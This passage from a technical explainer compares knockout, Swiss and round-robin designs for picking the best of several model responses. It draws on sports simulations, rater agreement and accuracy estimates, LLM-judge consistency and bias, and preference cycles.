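| Four groups | Round-robins in groups of eight, then knockouts | 176 |
| Double group | Two stages of round-robin groups, then knockouts | 208 |
| Swiss | 5 to 14 rounds | 80 to 224 |

A plain bracket for 32 players has only 31 matches. It leaves the losers unranked, so Sziklai and colleagues added brackets for eliminated players. First-round losers played for places 17 to 32, second-round losers for places 9 to 16, and so on. These extra matches bring the total to 80, the same as in five Swiss rounds.

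Three of the six sets of probabilities come from the ratings of real competitors in chess, soccer and tennis. The other three use the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = 0.5 + \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{rank}(B) - \text{rank}(A)}{100},$$

with a maximum of 1 and a skill value of 1, 5 or 10. If skill is 1, the best player beats the second best 51% of the time and the worst 81% of the time. If skill is 10, the best player beats the second best 60% of the time and never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower.

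The main measure is the number of inversions, or pairs that the final ranking puts in the wrong order. If a format ranks eight responses A, D, B, E, C, F, G, H when the true order is alphabetical, three of the 28 pairs are inverted, because D is ahead of B and C, and E is ahead of C. A weighted version penalises mistakes near the top more heavily. Another measure is the average true rank of the winner, which is 1 if the best response always wins. A similar measure covers the top eight.

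Swiss tournaments produced fewer inversions than every knockout or group format with the same number of matches. The table shows how often five Swiss rounds produced fewer inversions than the 80-match knockout. The middle column gives the average chance, calculated from the formula, that the better of two randomly chosen players wins.

| Win probabilities | Better player wins | Swiss has fewer inversions |
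|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | – | 56% |
| Skill = 1 | 61% | 64% |
| Soccer ratings | – | 67% |
| Tennis ratings | – | 71% |
| Skill = 5 | 87% | 90% |
| Skill = 10 | 94% | 94% |

A single round-robin was even more accurate, but it takes 496 matches. Playing it twice cut inversions by a further 15% with the chess ratings and 40% with the largest skill gaps.

### The same comparisons can give a different order

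Part of the Swiss system's advantage comes from how it turns results into a ranking. In the earlier example of a Swiss tournament with eight responses and an error-free rater, the comparisons were:

- Round 1: A–F, B–C, D–H, E–G
- Round 2: A–B, D–E, C–G, F–H
- Round 3: A–D, B–E, C–F, G–H

A knockout with placement matches could use the same 12 comparisons, with A–D as the final, B–E deciding third place, C–F fifth and G–H seventh. It would rank the responses A, D, B, E, C, F, G, H, which has three inversions. Ranking the same results by Swiss points and Buchholz scores gives no inversions and two ties.

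The knockout does worse because a first-round loser can finish no higher than fifth, even if it wins every later match. C lost only to B, yet it finishes behind E, which lost twice. With 32 players, a player who loses the first match and wins the next four comes 17th in the knockout but ties for second in a Swiss tournament. This helps explain why the Swiss advantage grows as the skill gaps widen. Wider gaps lead to fewer upsets, but an unlucky draw can still put a strong player in the wrong half of the ranking.

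A developer who has already run a bracket with placement matches can improve the ranking without collecting more comparisons by counting each response's wins and adjusting for the strength of its opponents, instead of using the places from the bracket.

The draw also affects second place, because the second-best player may meet the best before the final. *Lewis Carroll's proposed rules for tennis tournaments* (freerangestats.info, 2020) explains a remedy that Carroll, whose real name was Charles Dodgson, proposed for tennis. A player leaves only after acquiring three "superiors", meaning players who beat them or who beat someone who did. This gets the top three right if every result is right. With a fallible rater, one wrong answer could eliminate the best response, because its superiors would include the response that beat it and every response that had beaten that one.

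### When only the winner counts

Swiss tournaments lose most of their advantage when only the winner counts. Sziklai and colleagues found that knockout and draw-and-process formats were then competitive with Swiss tournaments of the same length, especially when skill gaps were large.

With 32 players and five rounds, the best player has the same chance of winning a Swiss tournament as a knockout bracket, if the first-round draw is random and there are no ties. Swiss pairing matches unbeaten players with one another, so their number halves each round until one is left, just as in a bracket. In both formats, the winner is the only player with five wins.

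With eight responses, three Swiss rounds find the best one as often as a knockout does, but take 12 comparisons instead of seven. A response that loses once can still finish second, but it can finish first only if there are more than three rounds.

Full comparison can do better, depending on the number of players. Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006), in *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, simulated players whose abilities followed a bell curve. Each player's performance varied as much between matches as ability varied between players, so the better of two randomly chosen players won 75% of the time. The table shows how often the best player won the tournament.

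| Players | One-shot contest | Knockout (matches) | Round-robin (matches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 60% (3) | 60% (6) |
| 8 | 46% | 50% (7) | 55% (28) |
| 16 | 37% | 42% (15) | 55% (120) |
| 128 | 22% | 30% (127) | 68% (8,128) |

In the one-shot contest, everyone performs once and the best performance wins. This resembles a best-of-$n$ pick in which the rater forms one impression of each response. With eight players, the one-shot contest was only four percentage points behind the knockout.

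With four players, the round-robin's three extra matches did not make the best player more likely to win. *Measuring the Relative Efficiency of Tournaments* (Pollard, Meyer and Pollard, 2015) gave the better player a 55%, 60% or 65% chance of winning each match, depending on the gap in rank. The best player won the round-robin 35.6% of the time. Averaging over the three possible brackets gives 35.6% for a random knockout too.

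The two formats give such similar results because small round-robins often end in ties for first place, which Pollard and colleagues broke by drawing lots. Among four evenly matched players, such ties happen half the time. A player who beats all the others also wins any bracket. If three tie with two wins each, each of them wins one of the three possible brackets, so a random bracket has the same effect as drawing lots. Only two-way ties produce a difference, and here it was negligible.

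In a large round-robin, the best player can lose several matches and still finish first. In Ryvkin and Ortmann's simulation with 128 players, a round-robin more than doubled the best player's chance of winning compared with a knockout, but it took 64 times as many matches.

Large skill gaps weaken this advantage. Sziklai and colleagues were surprised by how much worse the round-robin was than Swiss tournaments at identifying the winner when skill was 5 or 10. At a skill of 10, the results of 378 of the 496 matches are certain. The best player can expect 30.0 wins and the second best 29.4. Their matches against other players do almost nothing to separate them, so one upset can decide first place.

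Adding matches can make the strongest competitor less likely to win. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024) describes a study of the Czech ice hockey league, which plays a double round-robin followed by playoffs. The playoffs reduced the strongest team's chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%, because the knockout results could override a much longer record. A developer who runs a final bracket after a full comparison can avoid this by adding the new results to the old ones instead of starting again.

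#### Why earlier studies rated the Swiss system lower

Appleton's *May the best man win* (1995) compared formats by how often the best player won. Appleton recommended a seeded draw and process when there is time for only a few games, and a double round-robin when the players are closely matched and more games are possible. The Swiss system did not do well in his simulations of 8 and 16 players. But Sziklai and colleagues found that draw and process did not consistently beat Swiss tournaments, even at finding the best player.

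The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Appleton looked only at the winner, and on that measure a Swiss tournament has little or no advantage over a knockout. Sziklai and colleagues based their strongest claim on the full order. The studies also used different numbers of players and different win probabilities. Devriesere and colleagues point out that almost every study in this field uses its own model of win probabilities, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

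### Repeated matches and seeding

Sziklai and colleagues' triple knockout had three times as many matches as the ordinary one but reduced inversions by less than 8%. Draw and process did better with 160 matches than the triple knockout did with 240, because its second bracket gave players new opponents.

Repeating a match makes its result more reliable, but it can't correct finishing places that are wrong because of the draw. It also helps little when players are closely matched. For example, a player who wins 51% of single matches wins 51.5% of best-of-three contests. The triple knockout gave every pairing the same number of matches, whereas the Knockout algorithm described earlier repeats comparisons more in later rounds.

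Repeating matches helps more when there is a clear favourite and only the winner matters. Suppose one of 16 players beats each of the others 80% of the time. That player wins a bracket with one match per pairing 41% of the time. If every pairing is best of three, the favourite wins 90% of pairings and 64% of brackets, but the tournament takes 30 to 45 matches instead of 15. Appleton also found that triple matches greatly improved the best player's chances among eight players. Sziklai and colleagues found a smaller improvement with 32 players.

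Seeding helped less than its popularity suggests. With perfect knowledge of the true order, it improved the results by up to 10%. To estimate a realistic gain, Sziklai and colleagues measured how far 900 performances in six chess tournaments differed from the players' ratings beforehand. When they seeded players by rating but let true strengths differ from the ratings by similar amounts, the gain fell to at most 3%.

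That estimate is probably too low for chess. A player's performance over 9 to 11 games includes luck, so treating all of the difference as a change in strength makes the ratings look less accurate than they are. Even so, the upper limit with perfect seeding is modest.

Pollard and colleagues' four-player example shows that a small mistake can cancel the benefit of seeding. The best player had a 37.2% chance of winning with correct seeding and 35.6% in a random draw, but only 35.4% when the top two seeds were swapped. Poor seeding may matter more in double-elimination brackets. In *ArenaRL* (2026), which ranks AI agents' attempts at tasks, double elimination with random seeding ranked the attempts less accurately than single elimination with good seeding.

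Seeding can also interfere with the rest of a format. Appleton favoured a seeded draw and process, but Sziklai and colleagues found that seeding made their version of it worse. They suggest that seeding the first bracket led to poorer pairings in the second, which already had to avoid early rematches.

Seeding doesn't always help in real tournaments. Devriesere and colleagues cite a study of European club soccer in which better-seeded teams faced weaker opponents in the group stage but were no more likely to qualify for the knockout stage. A randomly drawn bracket without byes is also fair in the sense that a weaker player never has a better chance of winning the tournament than a stronger one, provided the win probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

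### How many Swiss rounds are enough

Extra rounds let the best player recover from a loss, but each one helps less than the last. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (Csató and Sziklai, 2026) simulated team chess, in which each match has four games and can end in a draw. It ran 40,000 tournaments for each setting, with 3 to 12 rounds for 32 teams and 3 to 9 rounds for 16.

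In the 16-team version, one team was clearly the strongest and the rest were equal. The favourite won 71.5% of its matches, drew 18.4% and lost 10.1%. If draws were settled by a coin toss, the favourite would win a four-round knockout 42% of the time. In the Swiss simulations, its chance of winning reached 71%. So a longer Swiss tournament can be much better than a knockout at finding the strongest team, but nine rounds take 72 matches, compared with 15 for the knockout.

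To measure suspense, Csató and Sziklai also calculated how often the leader was already certain to finish first before the last round, which makes that round "stakeless". Raising the favourite's chance from 67% to 71% increased the probability of a stakeless last round from 3.3% to more than 5.6%.

A developer who needs only the best response can stop comparing once the winner is certain. This would save few comparisons. With 32 teams and the Chess Olympiad's current scoring rule, the probability that the winner was already certain after seven rounds was just over 6%.

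A developer can send the same pair of responses to four raters, much as two chess teams play on four boards. Adding up all the votes gives a Borda count, while counting only which response wins the majority in each pair gives a Copeland count. The Chess Olympiad ranked teams by total board points until 2006, and since 2008 it has ranked them mainly by matches won. Csató and Sziklai found that using board points gave the better trade-off between accuracy and suspense, but this doesn't establish that it gives a more accurate order for the same number of rounds.

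### From players to responses

The simulations assume that every player has a fixed strength and always makes a full effort. This is doubtful for athletes but true of responses, since a text doesn't change between comparisons. Raters can tire, however, and a rater's misunderstanding can affect every comparison they make, while a player's bad day affects only one match. A developer who wants repeated comparisons to be as independent as repeated matches should therefore give them to different raters.

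Responses can also be in several comparisons at once. Ryvkin and Ortmann calculate an organiser's payoff as

$$V\rho - c_t S - c_m M,$$

where $V$ is the value of finding the best player, $\rho$ is the probability of doing so, $S$ is the number of stages, $M$ is the number of matches, and $c_t$ and $c_m$ are the costs of each. In sport, a round-robin of eight takes seven stages and a knockout takes three. With responses, full comparison takes one batch and the knockout still takes three, so waiting becomes an argument for full comparison.

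A better chance of finding the best response often doesn't justify comparing every pair. In the eight-player simulation, full pairwise comparison took 21 more comparisons than a knockout and raised that chance by five percentage points. If delay doesn't matter, the extra comparisons are worthwhile only when each judgment costs less than about 0.24% of the value of finding the best response. That limit rises with each batch of judgments the developer avoids waiting for.

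The size of the skill gaps also matters. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the more popular response in a pair, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs, a contractor chose the more popular response at most 84% of the time on average, which is between the simulations with a skill of 1 and 5. The best of the eight coffees would beat the worst only about 70% of the time. Responses that similar are closer to the simulations with chess ratings or a skill of 1, in which Swiss pairing had a small advantage over a knockout with placement matches.

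Neither Sziklai and colleagues nor Ryvkin and Ortmann included draws, so their results are harder to apply to preference data, where draws are common. When an LLM judge compared the trained counselling model in *PSYCHEPASS* with the original, 14.5% of comparisons had no winner. A knockout still has to pick one, which does little harm if the responses really are equally good. A Swiss tournament can record the draw, but two responses may then share first place after the usual number of rounds.

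The standard measures also don't account for the size of a mistake. Choosing the second-best response counts as a failure even if users could not tell it from the best, and swapping two nearly identical responses counts as a full inversion. The later version of Ryvkin and Ortmann's work, *The Predictive Power of Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (2008), also considers the expected ability of the winner. This measure is more useful to a developer who will show users one response, because it reflects how much worse the chosen response is than the best.

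## How rater errors affect each design

In the sports simulations, a formula set each player's chance of winning. To apply the results to responses, a developer needs to know how often raters choose the worse of two. Without an answer key, the developer can't measure this directly but can estimate it from how often raters agree with each other.

### From agreement to accuracy

As before, two raters who each pick the better response with probability $p$ have an agreement rate $a$ of

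$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that $p$ is about 0.84. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group, who contributed no training data and took no screening test, and its members agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time.

In recent papers, agreement between raters varies widely with the task. In *TaP* (2025), people compared responses from two language models to each of 300 prompts, and their agreement was close to 80%. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time, although the average comparison took them more than an hour. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56.0% of the time.

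| What raters compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy $p$ | Chance of three right answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 56.0% | 0.67 | 30% |
| Professional work | 71% | 0.82 | 55% |
| InstructGPT responses, training group | 72.6% | 0.84 | 59% |
| InstructGPT responses, second group | 77.3% | 0.87 | 66% |
| Responses from two models | about 80% | 0.89 | 70% |

The last column matters because the best of eight responses has to win three comparisons to win a knockout.

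These accuracies are rough, and probably too high. The formula assumes one response in each pair really is better and raters are equally accurate on every pair. If half the pairs were coin tosses and raters were right 97.5% of the time on the others, they would still agree about 72.6% of the time, but their average accuracy would be only 0.74. The formula also assumes raters make mistakes independently. Raters who always chose the longer response would agree every time, however often they were wrong. The *TaP* figure has a further problem because its raters could answer "tie".

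### One best response and equal rivals

A simple example shows how an accuracy of 0.84 affects each design. One response is best, and a rater prefers it to any rival with probability $p = 0.84$. The rivals are equally good, so a comparison between two of them is a coin toss. All errors are independent.

The best of eight responses wins a knockout with probability $p^3$, or 0.59. With four responses, it has to win only twice, so the probability is $p^2$, or 0.71.

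Full comparison of four responses takes six judgments instead of three, yet it chooses the best response with exactly the same probability if the organiser breaks ties at random. The calculation depends on how many of its three comparisons the best response wins:

- It wins all three with probability $p^3$ and finishes first.
- It wins two with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. The three comparisons among the rivals then have eight equally likely outcomes. In two of them, the rival that beat the best response also beats both other rivals and finishes first. In two more, the best response is in a three-way tie for first place, and in the remaining four it is in a two-way tie. Its chance of being chosen is therefore $(2 \times 0 + 2 \times \tfrac13 + 4 \times \tfrac12)/8 = \tfrac13$.
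- If it wins one or none, it can't finish first, because another response must have at least two wins.

Adding these up gives

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \times \tfrac13 = p^2.$$

Extra judgments help more in the final of the bracket than in the first round. If the final is best of three, the best response wins it with probability $p^2(3-2p)$, or 0.93, and wins the whole bracket with probability $0.84 \times 0.93 = 0.78$. This takes at most five comparisons. A best-of-three first round would also give 0.78, but the organiser would have to repeat both pairings because they wouldn't know which one included the best response. The Knockout algorithm also makes most of its repetitions in later rounds, when fewer pairs are left.

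The same assumptions give these results for eight responses:

| Design | Judgments | Best response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One pick from all eight | 1 | 43% |
| Knockout | 7 | 59% |
| Knockout, final best of three | 8–9 | 66% |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | 59% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 76% |
| Knockout, every pairing best of three | 14–21 | 81% |
| Full comparison, ties broken at random | 28 | 73% |

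The figure for one pick also assumes that raters follow the Plackett–Luce formula. Full comparison does worse than the best-of-three bracket because many of its judgments are between two of the other responses, not the best one. These judgments can't add to the best response's wins, but they give each of the other responses a chance to match its total by luck.

#### A warning when the result is doubtful

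Full comparison gives the organiser a better idea of whether to trust the winner. With four responses, either one response beats all the others or there is a tie for first place. A response that beats all the others is the best 83% of the time. Ties happen 29% of the time, and a random choice among the tied leaders is right in only 39% of them. The best response is among those leaders in 88% of ties, though, so a few more judgments could still find it.

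The winner of a plain bracket of four always has two wins and no losses, so its record can't show whether the result is less reliable than usual. The organiser can only assume that the winner has the average 71% chance of being the best.

### When asking again gives the same answer

Repeating a comparison helps only if the second answer can differ from the first. In *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), every answer has the same independent chance of being wrong. If the same pair is compared enough times, the majority answer is then very likely to be right, and the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies the case in which repeating a comparison always gives the same answer.

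If all errors were persistent in this sense, the best-of-three bracket of eight would fall from 81% to 59%, the same as a plain knockout. Full comparison would stay at 73%, because it never relies on asking about a pair twice.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, proved how closely full pairwise comparison can recover the true order despite rater errors. They assumed one answer per pair, with each answer more likely right than wrong. For a large set, no method can reliably find the exact order, because the only evidence for which of two neighbouring items ranks higher may be their direct comparison, and that answer may be wrong. But the order that contradicts the fewest answers is very likely to be close to the true one. The furthest any item lies from its true position grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, and the average distance doesn't grow.

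An item is unlikely to end up far from its correct rank because that takes many errors in the same direction. An item moves past nine others only if at least five of its nine comparisons with them are wrong. With an accuracy of 0.84, the probability of this is about 0.7%, compared with 3% for moving past five items and 16% for moving past one. The constants in the proof are much too large to give a useful guarantee for eight or 32 responses, but the reasoning still applies. Results against other opponents can outweigh a rater's error, but a bracket doesn't collect those results for a response that loses in the first round.

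This protection depends on errors in different pairs being independent, so several raters should share the pairs, even if each pair needs only one judgment.

#### How persistent errors are in practice

People often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Consistency was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but raters clearly don't just repeat their first judgment. But a rater who sees the pair again after five minutes may well remember the earlier answer, so an organiser who wants a fresh judgment can wait or ask someone else.

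LLM judges repeat their verdicts much more often. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare 4,000 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. Each judge gave three verdicts on about 500 of the pairs, and each verdict combined the judge's answers from seeing the responses in both orders. All three verdicts were identical for 81% to 100% of these pairs, depending on the judge, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 100%. With that judge, a best-of-three bracket would take twice as many verdicts as a plain one and almost always give the same result.

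### Errors that raters share

Asking several people can correct one person's misreading, but not a mistake that most of them make. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that both their crowdworkers and the LLM judges that simulated them preferred longer responses. When a reward model trained on such preferences chose the best of 16 responses, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570. Longer answers may sometimes be better, so not all of this increase was necessarily an error.

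Dubois and colleagues also added noise to their simulated judgments by reversing 25% of them at random. Such noise brings every win rate closer to 50% without changing which response is ahead. A response that would win 60% of comparisons wins 55% instead, so the developer needs about four times as many judgments to be equally sure that it is better.

A preference that raters share can put the worse response ahead, and repeating the judgment then makes that result more likely. If 60% of raters choose a long response over a better short one, the short response wins 40% of single judgments, 35% of best-of-three contests and 21% of contests decided by a majority of 15 judgments.

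If raters share a preference for length that helps longer responses against every opponent, full pairwise comparison can't correct for it, because the extra wins look the same as wins earned by quality. The effect is worst when two responses are close in quality, since even a mild preference can then decide the result. Close pairs are common in Swiss tournaments and in the last rounds of a knockout bracket, so these designs rely most on the judgments that the preference is most likely to distort.

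LLM judges appear to share many preferences. Arena, the company that runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, found that these judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim write that, in the same analysis, the user who had voted agreed with the judges only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve chose the same response. If each judge had been right 60% of the time and their errors had been independent, their unanimous choice would have been wrong less than 1% of the time, and a user with an accuracy of 0.84 would have agreed with it about 83% of the time. So either the judges shared preferences that users didn't have, or the users were much less reliable than InstructGPT's contractors, and both explanations are plausible.

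Han and Kim's own data have the same ambiguity. Three LLM judges from different companies all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of pairs, whereas the figure would have been 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. But each pair had only one user's vote, and a careless vote would make all three judges appear wrong at once.

Combining many votes removes most of this uncertainty. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models for which users had a clear favourite. With just 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reliably found the users' favourite in 22 of the 23. GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning off, failed to reliably find it in 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts. A developer who wants to match users' preferences would therefore learn more from a small set of human judgments that shows which judge to use than from extra verdicts by a poorly matched judge.

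### The Waterloo experiments

Yan's (2022) University of Waterloo thesis, *Offline Evaluation via Human Preference Judgments*, contains the most detailed test of adaptive pairing with people and noisy judgments. Yan studied dueling bandits, which are adaptive methods that often aim to find the best item. Yan first simulated several of these methods on 100 items, with at most 1,000 comparisons. The better item had a 75% chance of winning each comparison.

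| Method | Best item found in 1,000 runs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, ten judgments per pairing | 715 | 990 |
| PARWiS, which looks for likely challengers to the current leader | 537 | 1,000 |
| Pruning, then full comparison of the finalists | 502 | 599–759 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 124 | 1,000 |
| MergeDTS | 108 | 1,000 |

The knockout result is close to the survival calculation's prediction. The majority of ten judgments, with ties settled by lot, is right 95% of the time, and the best item must win about 6.7 pairings on average, allowing for byes, so its probability of winning the knockout is 0.71. The last two methods in the table are usually given millions of comparisons, so 1,000 was far too few for them.

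In each phase of the pruning method, every remaining item meets seven random opponents, and the items that lose most of their comparisons drop out. Once nine or fewer are left, the method compares every pair. A pruning phase takes about as many judgments as a knockout round with seven judgments per pairing. If errors are independent, the best item is equally likely to survive either one, with a 98% chance at an accuracy of 0.84. If errors are persistent, its chance is still 98% in a pruning phase, because the seven judgments involve seven different opponents, but only 84% in a knockout round.

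Yan's simulation couldn't show this advantage because it drew a new random answer each time it repeated a pair. In another respect, its scoring favored pruning. Pruning often returned several tied items and got credit if the best one was among them, while the knockout always returned a single item.

Yan and colleagues then tried the pruning method with crowdworkers, who compared text passages that answered 50 search questions. Each question had 31 passages on average, and the workers gave 10,697 usable judgments at about 36 cents each.

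For each question, the workers compared all the finalists a second time. The two rounds shared a top passage for only 22 of the 50 questions, even though each round could have several passages tied for first. The number of extra judgments implies about seven finalists per question, so two random choices would have overlapped roughly 30% of the time. Full comparison with one judgment per pair was therefore only moderately better than chance at picking the same winner twice. If each question had one clear best passage and judgments were 84% accurate, the rounds should have agreed more than half the time. The finalists were probably much closer in quality than the responses in the worked example, in which case choosing the wrong one did little harm.

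After collecting the judgments, the researchers discovered that some passages were exact copies of each other, which provided another test. For ten questions that had gone through pruning, the top passage had at least one copy, with 12 copies in total. Nine of the copies reached the top five. The other three didn't, and one of those was eliminated in the first pruning phase. Since each copy was exactly as good as the winner, only rater errors or an unlucky draw could explain why three missed the top five.

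Even so, the winners were useful when averaged over many questions. Yan used them to rank 63 sets of search results by how high each placed the winning passages. This ranking had a correlation above 0.8 with one based on all the workers' judgments, but the two were not independent because the same judgments had determined the winners.

The experiment shows that adaptive pairing is practical with crowdworkers, but it doesn't show that adaptive pairing is better than the alternatives. The workers didn't judge an equal number of random pairs for comparison, and Yan left the knockout, which had done best in the simulation, for future work.

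## When preferences form cycles

The error calculations assumed that responses have a true order, which raters sometimes get wrong. Now suppose a careful rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would give the same answers next week. In a knockout of three, one response gets a bye, and that response always wins:

| Bye | First comparison | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
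| C | A beats B | C beats A |

The organiser sees an unbeaten winner and has no reason to suspect that another draw would have produced a different winner. Full comparison takes one more judgment and shows a three-way tie. Adding a weak fourth response doesn't help, because whichever of A, B and C meets it in the first round wins the bracket. Two Swiss rounds with the same four responses have the same problem.

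If one response beats every other and the rater makes no errors, that response still wins any bracket, even when preferences among the rest form cycles. Voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner. An organiser can check for one with few extra comparisons. The winner of a bracket of eight has already beaten three responses, so four more comparisons, 11 in total, show whether it beats all seven. If it loses any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner would have won the bracket. With 32 responses, the bracket and the check take 57 comparisons, while full pairwise comparison takes 496.

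Without a Condorcet winner, the organiser needs another definition of the best response, such as the one with the most wins, and the savings in comparisons disappear. For example, nine responses can form cycles in which each beats exactly four others. If any one judgement were reversed, the response that had lost that pair would lead alone with five wins. To name a winner, the organiser must therefore judge every pair among the other eight responses, or 28 of the 36 pairs, because any missing judgement could put a different response ahead. This is an example of the $n^2$ limit that applies both to finding the best item and to ranking all the items when nothing constrains the win probabilities. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* credits that limit to two earlier papers.

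The Knockout algorithm still works under mild departures from strong stochastic transitivity. If A's margin over C is only guaranteed to be at least half the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C, the bound on the number of comparisons is four times as high. But this version still requires the items to have an underlying order, so it doesn't cover cycles.

### Counting circular triads

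Kendall and Babington Smith's test counts circular triads, the sets of three items whose results form a cycle. The organiser needs only each item's number of wins. As *Maximum number of strongly connected subtournaments* (1965) explains, every set of three without a cycle contains exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with $w_i$ wins plays that part in $\binom{w_i}{2}$ sets, so the number of circular triads is

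$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

Suppose eight responses finish a full comparison with 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. There are 56 sets of three, and the sum is 21 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 51, which leaves five circular triads. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* gives the coefficient of consistency as

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \frac{n(n^2-4)}{24} \text{ for even } n.$$

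For eight items, $T_{\max}$ is 20, so the coefficient is 0.75. It reaches zero only when four items have four wins each and four have three. Random answers give a higher average coefficient, 0.30, because they make each set of three items cyclic a quarter of the time, for an average of 14 circular triads.

According to a table in Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* (2009), a rater who answers at random produces seven or fewer circular triads among eight items less than 5% of the time. The five in the example are good evidence that the rater wasn't guessing. Iida notes that taste-test organisers assume the items have an order and use the test to check whether the taster can detect it, while decision analysts assume the person is competent and use it to check whether the items have an order. The count alone doesn't show whether inconsistency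 comes from the rater or the items.

The number of circular triads also doesn't show how many answers are wrong. In Kendall and Babington Smith's example, a dog chose between six foods, two at a time. It chose meat over every food except apple, but chose apple over no other food. Its answers contain five circular triads out of a possible eight, which is the average for random choices. But four of the five include the choice of apple over meat. Reversing that one answer would leave a single circular triad and raise the coefficient from 0.375 to 0.875. A rater who puts eight responses in perfect order except for preferring the worst to the best produces six circular triads, while one who only swaps two neighbours produces none.

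### Cycles from noise alone

Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and a rater judges each pair correctly with probability $p$. The answers form a cycle in two ways. The rater can get only A against C wrong, with probability $p^2(1-p)$, or get only that pair right, with probability $p(1-p)^2$. Together these come to

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p).$$

If raters have an accuracy of 0.84, as estimated from the agreement between InstructGPT's contractors, about 13% of triads would be circular. Eight responses would then have an average of 7.5 circular triads, just above the cut-off of seven, even though their true order is clear. A developer who discarded raters for failing the test would lose many ordinary ones.

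Comparing raters' answers with their own earlier ones gives a similar figure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters gave the same answer after three days 68.0% of the time. If each rater had a fixed order of preference and departed from it at random, they would follow that order in 80% of comparisons and produce cycles in 16% of triples.

Showing that a cycle is real takes many judgments. If raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, the organiser needs about 400 judgments to put the result two standard errors above one half, and needs the same evidence for each of the other two pairs. Eight responses form 56 triples, so a search for the most convincing cycle will probably find one that is due to luck.

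### Cycles in one person's preferences

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether an individual's preferences can form a lasting cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that they can do so consistently and predictably under certain experimental conditions. Participants chose between gambles that Tversky had constructed for the purpose.

One explanation is that people ignore small differences on the attribute they care about most, but not large ones. Suppose a rater cares most about accuracy but overlooks a difference of one error. A has no errors, B has one and C has two, but C has the best style and A the worst. The rater prefers B to A and C to B for style, but A to C for accuracy. The car buyers in Shah and colleagues' example followed a similar rule without producing a cycle, because the cars ranked in the same order on both attributes.

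*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) explains that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because the statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking. In its models, a person always has a consistent order in mind, but the order can change from one choice to the next. Someone might rank the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. They would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, without ever holding a cyclic preference. The paper reports that data from many studies designed to elicit cycles are consistent with such models.

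Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task. They found that many people's choices predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This doesn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because a person who switches between orders can also violate the condition. The dispute matters less for organising a tournament than for psychology, because the win probabilities form a cycle under either explanation. Repeating the comparisons therefore confirms the cycle, and the draw still decides who wins a bracket.

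### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

The majority's preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Hiring more raters only makes the cycle more certain.

An organiser who sends each pair to different people can't tell a cycle that appears only in the totals from one in each person's preferences. If each rater judges all three pairs, the organiser can see that individual raters' answers are mostly consistent and only the totals form a cycle. Collecting rankings also reveals the three groups, but can't show whether any rater would have given cyclic answers.

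Large sets of responses are more likely to contain a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a lower limit on this probability for raters with random preferences by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. With three raters who each pick one of the six possible orders at random, three responses form a majority cycle 5.6% of the time. Eight responses contain two separate groups of three, so the chance of a cycle is at least 11%, and for 32 responses it is at least 43%. Real raters share many tastes, which should make cycles rarer. A cycle among weak responses doesn't affect which response is best overall.

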